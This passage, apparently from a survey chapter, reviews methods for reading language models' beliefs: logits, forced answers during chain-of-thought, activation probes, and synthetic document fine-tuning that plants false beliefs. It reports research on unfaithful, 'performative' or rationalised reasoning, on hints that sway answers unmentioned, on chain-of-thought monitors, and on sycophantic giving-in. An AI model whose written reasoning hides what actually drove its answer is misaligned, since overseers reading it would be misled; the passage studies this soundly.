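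*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested language models against the martingale condition and found that they violated it on artificial tasks such as generating random numbers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim and colleagues tested the condition on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They prompted the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question many times in a row, one letter per line, and read the probabilities of the letters at each step. The model's own answers give it no new information about the question, so the probabilities should stay the same on average. Instead, they shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

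The researchers reduced the drift by starting the list with five "seed" answers that they had sampled separately from the ordinary prompt. They also fine-tuned the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. The table compares the resulting answers with a single direct reading.

| Method | Accuracy, TinyMMLU | ECE, TinyMMLU | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | ECE, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
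| Direct reading | 61.2% | 0.246 | 78.0% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0% | 0.176 | 50.0% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2% | 0.128 | 78.0% | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2% | 0.157 | 77.0% | 0.067 |

Using five seeds made the probabilities more stable on both sets of questions, but compared with the direct reading, calibration improved on one set and got worse on the other. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't ensure good calibration.

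They also suggest that the model reaches its true belief only after the initial drift. The accuracy figures make this doubtful, because without seeds the repeated answers were right only 50% of the time on CommonsenseQA, compared with 78% for the direct reading. Copying could also explain the stability. A program that picked each new letter in proportion to how often it had already appeared would satisfy the martingale condition exactly, without using the question.

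Tests of stated probabilities need separate treatment because a model can do arithmetic before it writes a number. Filbry and colleagues, who work mainly with stated beliefs, ask models about related future events, such as whether a film will reach a certain rating, and check whether the probabilities are consistent, both within one chat and across separate chats. They also test how models update on evidence. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' theorem. Modern reasoning models computed the exact result when the problem had a formula, and came close when it had none if they could run code. This shows that these models can do the calculation, but it is weak evidence about the probabilities they would assign to "Yes" and "No" before reasoning.

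## Answers read before and after reasoning

Logits taken right after a question show how the model would answer if it had to do so immediately. Many models now write a chain of thought first, which can lead them to an answer whose logit was only slightly ahead at first, or even the lowest of the candidates.

### Why writing the steps changes the reading

To answer "Is 17 × 23 + 9 greater than 399?", the model must compute the product, then the sum, then the comparison. In one pass through the network, each layer can use only results from earlier layers, and the number of layers is fixed. If the product is ready only near the last layer, too few layers remain for the other steps. Once the model has written "391", the next pass receives that number as input and can use all its layers for the sum and the comparison.

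The readings might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Text before "Answer:" | Yes | No | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| The question and "17 × 23 = 391." | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.73 |
| The same and "391 + 9 = 400." | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.60 |

The first reading doesn't mean that the model has weighed the evidence and found it balanced. One pass was too short for the calculation.

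Real models can show the same gap. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B puzzles in which it had to follow several rules to pick one of a handful of candidates. It got 17.8% right when it answered directly, about the same as the 17.9% expected from guessing, and 51.1% when it wrote out its reasoning first. A researcher who read only the logits before any reasoning would have concluded that the model couldn't solve the puzzles, although it could work out about half the answers.

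### The answer now and the answer after reasoning

Let $x$ be the question and $c$ a cue such as "Answer:". The immediate probability of an answer $a$ is

$$P_{\text{now}}(a) = P(a \mid x, c)$$

The model could write many different chains of thought $r$, each with its own probability. Averaged over all of them, the probability of $a$ is

$$P_{\text{reasoned}}(a) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r, c)$$

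Suppose the model does the arithmetic correctly in 90% of its chains and then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99. In the other 10%, it gets the product wrong, arrives at a total below 399 and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.01. The reasoning-averaged probability is $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.89$. So the model has an immediate probability of 0.52, a reasoning-averaged probability of 0.89, and a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01 at the end of any one chain.

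A researcher can't sum over every possible reasoning chain, but can sample some and average their final probabilities. With 100 chains and a true value near 0.9, the standard error is at most about 0.03. The researcher has to average probabilities, not logit differences. The average logit difference here would be 3.68, which converts to a probability of 0.98 and leaves out most of the chance of an arithmetic slip.

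The martingale test would count the move from 0.52 to an average of 0.89 as drift. But that test assumes an agent that already knows everything that follows from its evidence. A language model doesn't, and the written steps give it results that it had not yet computed. (Reasoning can also change a bias towards "yes" or "no", as described earlier, so not all of a shift has to come from the calculation.)

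If a model will answer without reasoning, the probability read before reasoning is better evidence of its belief, but if it will reason before acting, the probability averaged over samples of its reasoning is a better guide to what it will end up treating as true.

### Single tokens that decide the outcome

A chain of thought can also settle on an answer by chance. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for what they call forking tokens, where choosing one likely token over another sends the rest of the text towards a different answer. At position $t$ of a reply, they estimated the probability of eventually reaching answer $a$:

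$$o_t(a) = \sum_w P(w \mid x, r_{<t})\; o_{t,w}(a)$$

Here $r_{<t}$ is the reply up to that point, $w$ is a possible next token, and $o_{t,w}(a)$ is the probability-weighted share of continuations that end in $a$ if the next token is $w$. This is the formula for written answers from the section on first tokens, applied at every position. At each position, they tried up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations for each token. Analyzing one reply took about a million sampled tokens, so they studied only 30 questions for each of seven tasks, all with GPT-3.5.

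One question required GPT-3.5 to name an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Over the first 33 tokens of the reply, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The next token began the name "Mia Sara", an actress born on 19 June 1967, and nearly all continuations from there gave her as the answer. The probability of the top answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last. A researcher who read only the last token would have found the model confident and missed that another likely token earlier in the reply would have led to a different confident answer.

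Forks also appeared at words and symbols with no obvious meaning. In a maths problem, the leading answer depended on whether the model next wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". The statistical test detected at least one abrupt change in 63% of replies on a task about joining the last letters of names, 43% on MMLU, 27% on school maths and none on a simple coin-flip task. These figures come from an older model without reasoning training, but the problem for measuring belief is more general. A reading of 0.99 at the end of one chain is conditional on everything in that chain, including steps the model could easily have written differently.

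### Forced answering

To follow a model's answer through its reasoning, researchers cut the chain off at successive points, add an answer cue and read the candidates. If the chain has steps $r_1, \ldots, r_n$, the reading after step $t$ is

$$f_t(a) = P(a \mid x, r_1, \ldots, r_t, c)$$

The series starts with the immediate probability, $f_0$, and ends with the probability after the complete chain, $f_n$. For a reasoning model, researchers also have to insert the marker that closes the reasoning, so that the next token belongs to the reply. Researchers can use the same stopping points to score a whole sentence, as in the later section on test awareness.

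*LIFT* (2025) includes a measure of how much the answer depends on step $i$ and everything after it, which in this notation is $\log f_n(a) - \log f_{i-1}(a)$. In the arithmetic example, this measure is $\log(0.99/0.52) = 0.64$ when both steps are removed and 0.15 when only the second is removed.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made the method well known. The researchers gave a chat model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions, sampled 100 chains for each question, and forced an answer after every sentence. The chains were short, averaging four sentences. In the table, "early" is the average disagreement between the forced answers and the answer after the full chain, where 0 means they always agreed. "Mistake" is the same measure when the researchers instead inserted an error into the chain and let the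 model continue from there.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning | Early | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC, easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning changed the answer in more than 60% of the algebra chains, but in fewer than 10% on both ARC sets and OpenbookQA. On LogiQA, it changed many answers but left accuracy almost the same, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected wrong ones.

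Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with a string of dots. Each dot adds another pass through the network but records no intermediate result. Accuracy didn't rise on any task, which fits the explanation above that the benefit comes from what the steps contain, although a model trained to use such filler might behave differently.

A researcher's preliminary experiments, posted on an online forum, compared forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning with sampling new continuations from the same point. They used Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, without reasoning training, on arithmetic questions with three options. The 4-billion-parameter model got 42% right without reasoning and 88% with it. When a chain of reasoning ended in the right answer, new continuations from almost any point in it usually reached that answer too. Forced answers were much less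 certain, and even 60% to 80% of the way through the chain they were barely better than at the start. Linear probes on the models' activations also stayed near chance until the number appeared in the text.

The researcher had hoped to see beliefs updating step by step but couldn't measure this. The two results are compatible, because a model can be very likely to reach an answer that it hasn't computed yet. In terms of the formulas above, the reasoning-averaged probability was high from early on while $f_t$ stayed low. The failure may be due to the models' age and size, so it is weak evidence about models trained to reason.

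### When reasoning models settle on an answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They predicted each model's eventual answer from partial chains of thought by forcing the model to answer, by applying probes to its activations, and by showing only the text to a second language model, the monitor. They told the monitor not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet indicate a choice.

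On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, forced answers and probes predicted the final answer well from the start, while the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and mostly improved together. The table shows the average difference between the rate at which each method's accuracy rose and the monitor's rate. A value near 0 means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model reached it.

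| Model and questions | Forced answer against monitor | Probe against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.505 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.334 | 0.435 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.185 | 0.227 |

The instruction to reply "N/A" makes the monitor cautious, which widens the gap early in a chain. But the monitor got the same instruction for both sets of questions, so caution alone can't explain why the gap almost vanishes for DeepSeek-R1 on the harder set. How hard the questions are for the particular model also seems to matter. On MMLU-Redux, probes could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's final answer early in the chain, while for a version with 1.5 billion parameters their accuracy started near chance and improved mostly in the second half.

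Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were still working out the answer. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option over 90% from the beginning, but DeepSeek-R1 still went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe first favoured the answer for Python 2, then switched when the text turned to the differences in Python 3. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" were also rarer in responses where confidence was high throughout, at 0.020 per step against 0.045 in DeepSeek-R1's other MMLU responses. Within a chain, these phrases sometimes came before a shift in the probe's reading and sometimes after it, and the pattern varied with the model and the questions.

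The type of task also matters. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced several Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS 20B to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same from before the first sentence to the end.

| Task | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B | GPT-OSS 20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 99.0% | 87.3% |
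| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.9% | 56.1% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 60.1% | 74.7% |
| Maths with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 31.2% | 9.9% |

The paper's title fits tool selection much better than maths, where reasoning usually changed the answer at some point. Many changes were brief. On multiple-choice questions, the forced answer typically changed once or twice per chain and changed back within a few sentences. On three harder benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond and competition maths, 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change.

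The tokens after the last change of answer may still be useful. We can tell which change was the last only in hindsight, and a model that checks its work and finds no error produces the same record of answers as one that pads its response. A check that would have caught a mistake is useful even if the answer stays the same.

The definition of "settled" can also change the result. *Drop the Act* (2026) places the commitment point at the first step where the forced answer is correct, and counts every later step as performative. Suppose the right answer is C and the forced answers after six steps are C, B, D, D, C and C. By this definition, the model committed at step 1 and the other five steps were performative. Datta and colleagues would instead look for the last change, at step 5, which leaves only step 6 after it. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so the first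 definition will often count a lucky guess as an early commitment.

Reasoning can make a model much more certain of an answer without changing the answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's forced answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of test questions. Reasoning concentrated probability on the leading candidate for about two thirds of the questions. If an answer's probability rises from 0.35 to 0.95 and it leads throughout, a record of only the top answer shows no change. Forced readings should therefore include the probabilities as well as the top answer.

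A probe can also pick up the candidate a model is about to name rather than the answer it will finally give. Han and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3.5 4B's activations just before its reasoning first named a wrong candidate. The probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected from guessing. The final answer became readable mainly just before the model wrote it, with accuracy rising from 18.2% sixteen tokens before to 85.7% one token before. On MMLU questions with Qwen3 8B, however, a different kind of probe read the final answer much better than the next candidate, which is consistent with *Reasoning Theater*. So reading the answer early on one kind of question doesn't show that models generally decide early.

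### Easy question or rationalisation

If the forced answer stays the same from start to finish, the reasoning may be a rationalisation, in which the model picks an answer for some other reason and then writes an argument for it. Or the question may have been easy enough to answer in one pass.

The variation with difficulty favours the second explanation for ordinary test questions. Answers stay the same mostly where the model does well without reasoning, as with easy science questions, and change where it needs the steps, as with algebra. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that answers with and without reasoning agreed mostly on questions where the model already had a strong belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more common where its belief was weak. Agreement between the two answers is therefore a poor test of unfaithfulness. *Post-Hoc Reasoning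 in Chain of Thought* (2026) adds that a model with high initial confidence gains little from deriving the answer again, and may do better returning to its first answer than following a chain that contains an error.

An experiment can separate the explanations by changing what the model is inclined to answer while keeping the question the same. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes adding a cue such as "An expert thinks the answer is B". Without a cue, 58% of responses contained at least one step that mattered for the final answer, compared with only 15% with a cue. The subject matter was no easier, so the cue must have determined the answer in many cases. Following the cue can be sensible, since an expert's opinion is evidence, but it becomes rationalisation if the model presents the answer as the result of its own analysis. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that a hint can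 shift a model's answers even when its reasoning never mentions the hint.

More direct evidence comes from changing the network's internal state. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict from a model's activations whether it would call a tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction associated with this decision reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The model's written reasoning then often justified the new choice, even though the intervention, not the reasoning, had caused it.

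Altering the reasoning text tests whether the answer depends on what the model writes. When Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes, the final answer changed often on algebra and rarely on easy science questions. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) moved whole chains of reasoning between three training stages of the same 7-billion-parameter model on addition problems. All three got more sums right after reading chains from the final stage than after reading chains from the earlier ones. The chains must have contained something useful, because the model that read them was the same in each comparison.

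On this evidence, when a model gives the same answer to an easy factual question before and after reasoning, it most likely recalled the answer and then added an unnecessary explanation. The evidence for rationalisation is stronger when a hint or an intervention has supplied the answer. An unnecessary explanation can still mislead readers by making the question look undecided when the model would have given the same answer immediately.

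### How forcing can disturb the answer

A forced answer, like a prefilled reply, continues text that the model didn't choose. The experimenter also cuts off reasoning that the model was about to continue. Each token of the cue adds a forward pass, so the model may compute an answer in response to the interruption rather than output one it already had.

*Reasoning Theater* reports signs of this problem in the versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The accuracy of their forced answers fell in the second half of the chain, even though more of the reasoning was available. Boppana and colleagues suggest that these models may have relied too heavily on whatever they were computing at that moment, and produced a plausible answer instead of their actual view. If a chain stops just after "Now consider option B", for example, the mention of B could raise its probability. In the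 forum experiments, the smaller models also preferred different letters at different points in the chain. Probes trained on the forced answers learned these preferences, which at first looked like changes in belief.

The forced reading can also depend more on the reasoning text than on the question. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, where the model had chosen a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the forced reading gave the action that belonged to the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the action that belonged to the prompt 0.13 to 0.17. This shows that the text influences the choice, but it also means that a forced reading may largely reflect the action the text seems to be leading to, which anyone could infer from reading it.

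Some parts of the procedure seem to matter little. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports stable results across different stop-and-answer wordings, random seeds and methods of extracting answers. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) compared forced answers chosen by greedy decoding with sampled ones on 240 chains and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.7 points (95% interval −0.3 to 1.8). But every condition in these comparisons interrupted the model, so the comparisons can't reveal an effect that all interruptions share. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists this as one limitation of the method, because asking for only the answer may make the model process the question differently.

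A researcher can reduce these problems by reporting the total probability of the candidate answers at each stopping point, rotating the option labels, and including an answer such as "not yet decided". Sampling many continuations from the same point avoids the interruption. These continuations show where the reasoning is likely to end, but not whether the model could already have given the answer at that point.

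## Checks against internal states and trained-in beliefs

A forced answer still depends on how the model turns its computations into an answer word. Researchers can bypass that step by reading the activations, the vectors that the network's layers compute for each token. They can also train a model to believe something false and check whether the logits reflect the new belief.

### How a probe reads activations

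To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, run each one through the model, and save the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the statement. The simplest probe is the difference between the average vector for true statements, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and the average for false ones:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = w \cdot h$$

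A new statement with activation vector $h$ gets a high score if $h$ lies far along the direction $w$. Many studies instead use logistic regression, which fits the direction that best separates the two groups and converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. With either method, researchers then test the probe on statements not used to build it.

A logit difference has the same form, because each logit is itself a dot product with the last layer's vector:

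$$z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}} = (w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}}) \cdot h$$

Comparing answer logits uses a direction that is part of the model, whereas a probe's direction comes from the researcher's labelled examples. A probe can also read any layer. It can therefore find information that the answer tokens miss, but also information that the model never uses.

### Ranking answers from the inside

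Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues used a probe to test whether models know more than their output probabilities show. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question with a set $A$ of right answers and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones, a scoring method $S$ earns

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(a) > S(b)}{|A| \times |W|}, \qquad a \in A,\; b \in W$$

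This resembles AUROC, except that it only compares answers to the same question.

The researchers used 1,700 questions that are hard to guess, such as who someone married or which company made a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, had another language model grade them, and added the right answer if it wasn't among them. They scored each answer by its string probability, its length-averaged probability, P(True), and a probe on the activations after the question and answer. The probe's training questions were of the same four kinds as the test questions but shared no people, companies or works with them, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising facts.

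One question asked which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The table gives Gemma's scores.

| Answer | String probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
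| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ordered every pair correctly, but its highest score was only 0.465. If the scores were probabilities, every answer would be more likely wrong than right.

The probe beat all the output-based scores for every model and every kind of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, which would raise a $K$ of 0.60 to 0.84, and was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. A smaller test on Qwen3 32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, found a gap of 12.5%. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *LLMs Know More than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2025) also reports that a model may encode the right answer and still consistently generate a wrong one.

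Some of the gap may come from how Gekhman and colleagues measured the output-based scores. P(True) was the best of these scores in every setting, so asking the model to check an answer recovers some of what its string probability misses. But they used one wording of each question, and the probe was trained on labelled examples while P(True) was not. A better prompt might narrow the gap. The researchers call their result a lower bound because a better probe might widen it.

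The practical benefit was small. Picking the answer with the highest probe score from the 1,000 samples gave the right answer 23.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% for picking the most probable string and 21.2% for greedy decoding.

A probe can also predict correctness without reading anything specific to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues) trained classifiers to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard evaluation, classifiers that read another model's activations did about as well as those that read the model's own. The classifiers may have learned which questions are hard. *Inside-Out* avoids this problem because it compares answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty is the same for all of them.

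### Separating a judgment from its expression

A model's activations can also encode a judgment that its output expresses poorly. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and trivia, then judge their own answers. They built a probe from the last layer's activations just before the reply to "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." They then changed the instruction while keeping the question and answer the same.

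The table gives each score's average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, across 14 combinations of model and question set.

| Instruction | Logit difference | Ordinary probe | Isolated judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct?", Yes or No | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| "Correct?", A for correct, B for incorrect | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.808 |
| "Incorrect?", Yes or No | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 |
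| "Correct?", but "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 |
| "Correct?", but "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 |

When the question changed from "correct" to "incorrect", the ordinary probe's performance fell as much as the logit difference's did. A simplified example with two-number activations shows why. The first number is +1 if the model judges the answer correct and −1 if not, and the second is +1 if it is about to reply "Yes" and −1 if "No". With the ordinary question, a right answer gives (1, 1) and a wrong one (−1, −1), so the probe's direction is (2, 2). With the negated question, a right answer gives (1, −1) and a wrong one (−1, 1). The probe scores both at 0, so it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

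For the same answer, only the second number changes between the two questions, so that number must reflect the instruction. Removing the second number from the probe leaves (2, 0), which scores a right answer at 2 and a wrong one at −2 under either question.

Jang and colleagues did this with full-sized vectors. They took the differences between activations for the same input under different instructions and found the directions that recurred most, typically about eight. If the columns of $E$ are those directions, the corrected probe is

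$$w_{\text{isolated}} = (I - EE^\top)\,w$$

The researchers needed truth labels to build $w$ but not to find $E$. They found $E$ using negated questions from two other tasks, one about whether a statement follows from another and one about whether a response is safe. They did not use the negated question about correctness.

Negating the question made the logit difference fail in one model and the ordinary probe fail in another. On trivia, it cut the AUROC of Qwen 2.5 7B's logit difference from 0.838 to 0.432, slightly worse than chance. In the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, the logit difference's AUROC barely changed, from 0.855 to 0.853, but the ordinary probe's fell from 0.859 to 0.174. That probe had partly learned to predict "Yes", so it gave the wrong result when the model correctly switched to "No".

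The judgment was readable well before the last layer. Halfway through the network, the ordinary probe scored 0.786 on the plain question and 0.783 on the negated one. At 90% of the depth, it scored 0.813 and 0.632. In another test, the researchers trained the probe on the model's own "Yes" and "No" verdicts instead of the correct answers. Where negation reversed a verdict, the isolated judgment still matched the verdict on the plain question, with an AUROC of 0.953.

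For someone choosing a readout, the most useful comparison may be between the logit difference for the plain question (0.788) and the isolated judgment for the negated one (0.802). Asking the plain question recovers most of what the internal method does, without access to activations. The isolated judgment is more useful when the instruction can't be simplified or when a researcher needs to know why a verdict changed.

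### What a probe leaves open

Probes often fail outside the data used to build them. Jang and colleagues cite several studies, including Levinstein and Herrmann's, in which truth probes transferred badly to other datasets or logical forms. Jang and colleagues' own results show that tuning a probe to score best on familiar prompts can make it transfer worse. One version of a logistic probe scored 0.84 on the Yes/No format but 0.75 when "B" meant correct. A more constrained version scored 0.83 on the Yes/No format and 0.81 on the letters.

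A probe trained on the facts also doesn't quite measure belief. Suppose a model mistakenly believes Sydney is Australia's capital. A probe that correctly read this belief would give "Sydney is the capital" a high score, and the benchmark would count that as an error. High accuracy therefore shows that the activations contain information related to the truth, but not what the model believes when the model is wrong. Training on the model's own verdicts avoids this problem but makes the probe depend on the answer words again.

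Finding information in the activations also does not show that the model uses it, which is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief. Interventions give some evidence of use. When Jang and colleagues added the ordinary probe's direction to activations three quarters of the way through the network, the logit difference moved towards "correct" by 2.39 per unit, while random directions had almost no effect. But moving from one unit below the original value to one unit above it raised the share of "correct" verdicts by only 9.3 percentage points. The experiment shows that this direction can influence the answer, but it is still unknown whether the isolated judgment has its own causal role.

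A comparison with logits can also be unfair when the probe uses more of the model's text. Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, tried to detect when a model gives in to a mistaken user. Their activation-based score had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.73 on three small models, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for a log-probability comparison. However, they computed the activation-based score across the model's written explanation and took the log-probabilities before the model had written anything, so this difference in timing may explain the gap. They also acknowledge that their probe may reflect a particular prompt template.

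The same caution applies to probes that separate tests from real requests, because they may have learned a difference in writing style. A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be in another layer or in a form that a single direction can't capture.

### Giving a model a false belief

For ordinary questions, researchers have no record of the model's beliefs to check a readout against. They can partly make up for this by training a belief into the model. If they train it on many documents that treat an invented company as real, a good readout should then show a stronger belief that the company exists.

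Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning. The documents, such as news articles and evaluation reports, described the unusual behaviour of an AI model from an invented company, Nexus Research. Researchers usually train the finished chat model on such documents. The paper proposes "grafting", which means training the base model instead and adding the resulting change in its weights to the chat model's weights.

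To measure belief, they compared completions of prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", where Tavoxidine is an invented drug name. They tried 15 prompts on the unmodified models and kept the seven that best separated real things from invented ones. On Qwen3 14B, the "real or fictional" prompt separated them by 89 percentage points, "Is … something that actually exists?" by only 13, and "In truth, … is" by none. Without testing the prompts on things known to be real or invented, a researcher using one of the rejected prompts could have concluded that the model couldn't tell penicillin from an invented drug.

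For each prompt, they averaged the probability of each completion over its tokens and renormalised the two results. They then averaged over the seven prompts and several system instructions, which reduces the influence of any one phrasing. The final score isn't strictly a probability because of the averaging over tokens.

The table shows the scores for Qwen3 14B before and after training, on a subset of 125 entities. "Sampled" is the share of written continuations that treated the entity as real, excluding unclear ones. All figures are percentages. Those after training are averages over four versions of the documents, each describing a different behaviour.

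| Entities | Unmodified: tokens | Sampled | Chat model trained: tokens | Sampled | Grafted: tokens | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 91.3 | 99.7 | 91.5 | 98.5 | 90.9 | 97.9 |
| Well-known fiction | 6.5 | 0.9 | 52.8 | 30.3 | 28.6 | 8.1 |
| Invented for the test | 5.7 | 1.4 | 60.1 | 58.2 | 22.8 | 10.5 |
| Described in the documents | 17.0 | 0.0 | 94.1 | 98.2 | 97.3 | 98.4 |

Both kinds of training installed the intended belief, but the belief also spread to entities that the documents never mentioned. Direct training raised the score for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, from 3% to 53%, and the score for Harry Potter from 1% to 55%. With grafting, the scores rose to 18% and 25%. Nutter and colleagues call this spread "reality drift".

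A model can learn the false claims with little drift. In another experiment, the researchers trained a base model on the documents before turning it into a chat model. Its scores for the target entities were about as high as those of the other versions, but its score for invented entities was only 5 points above a control model's.

### Checking the tokens against samples

Together, the candidate completions often had little probability. Their median total probability was below 0.05 in four of the seven prompts on Qwen and five on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers therefore sampled eight continuations for each combination of entity, prompt and system instruction, and had another language model judge whether each one treated the entity as real.

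The two methods had a correlation of 0.974 (95% interval 0.961 to 0.985) across 72 group averages, one for each combination of model, training stage, training method and class of entity. This is good evidence that low mass didn't reverse the comparisons between groups, but it doesn't show much about how accurate a single reading is or whether the two methods give the same levels.

After direct training, the tokens did give higher levels of belief in well-known fiction than the samples, at 52.8% against 30.3% on Qwen and 44.8% against 17.6% on Llama. The sampled figures are imperfect too, because they depend on how one counts unclear replies. For invented entities on Llama, the judge could classify only 32% of the continuations after direct training and 71% after grafting. The difference between the two methods is 59.7 points if one leaves out the unclear replies and 24.6 if one counts each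 as half a belief. Grafting causes less drift in both cases, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

### Why tokens and probes disagree about the damage

Nutter and colleagues also trained truth probes on the unmodified model, using statements about cities, translations, numbers and general facts, and then applied them to the trained models. On Qwen, direct training left the token scores of real entities at about 91% but raised those of invented ones from 6% to 60%. The probe scores fell from 76% to 60% for real entities and rose only from 45% to 50% for invented ones. The token scores suggest that the model came to believe in invented things, but the probe scores suggest mainly that it became less sure of real ones.

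A likely explanation is that both readings combine the same loss of separation between real and invented entities with different overall shifts. Converting these averages to log-odds allows the two parts to be measured separately. The gap between the real and invented averages measures separation, and their midpoint measures the overall shift.

| Reading | Gap before | Gap after | Midpoint before | Midpoint after |
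|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 5.16 | 1.97 | −0.23 | 1.39 |
| Probe | 1.35 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The gap between real and invented entities shrank by a similar amount on both measures, 62% on the tokens and 70% on the probes. The midpoint between the two groups rose by 1.6 on the tokens but fell by 0.3 on the probes. A general preference for the word "real" could explain this difference. If training lowered the scores of real entities by 1.6, raised those of invented ones by 1.6, and also made the model favour the word "real" by another 1.6, the token scores of real entities would stay the same and those of invented ones would rise by 3.2, which matches the token results.

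Averaging over the seven prompts couldn't have removed a growing preference for the word "real", because "real" means "exists" in all seven and comes first in the six that list both options. Rewording some prompts so that "real" denied the claim, or using letters as the answers and listing the options in both orders, would help separate this preference from belief.

The probe's scores can also shift because its direction and zero point came from the unmodified model, and training moved the activations it reads. Even on ordinary factual statements, its AUROC in the chat format fell from 0.978 to 0.899 after direct training. A general shift of the activations towards "false" would lower the scores of both real and invented entities, which would make the damage seem concentrated in the real ones.

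This explanation treats averages as single probabilities, so its figures are approximate. The loss of separation doesn't depend on the conversion. The probes' AUROC for telling real entities from fiction fell from 0.84 to 0.65 after direct training and to 0.75 after grafting, and a shift common to all the scores can't change an AUROC. Neither reading can establish whether the model began to believe in invented things or to doubt real ones.

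### Replacing a known fact

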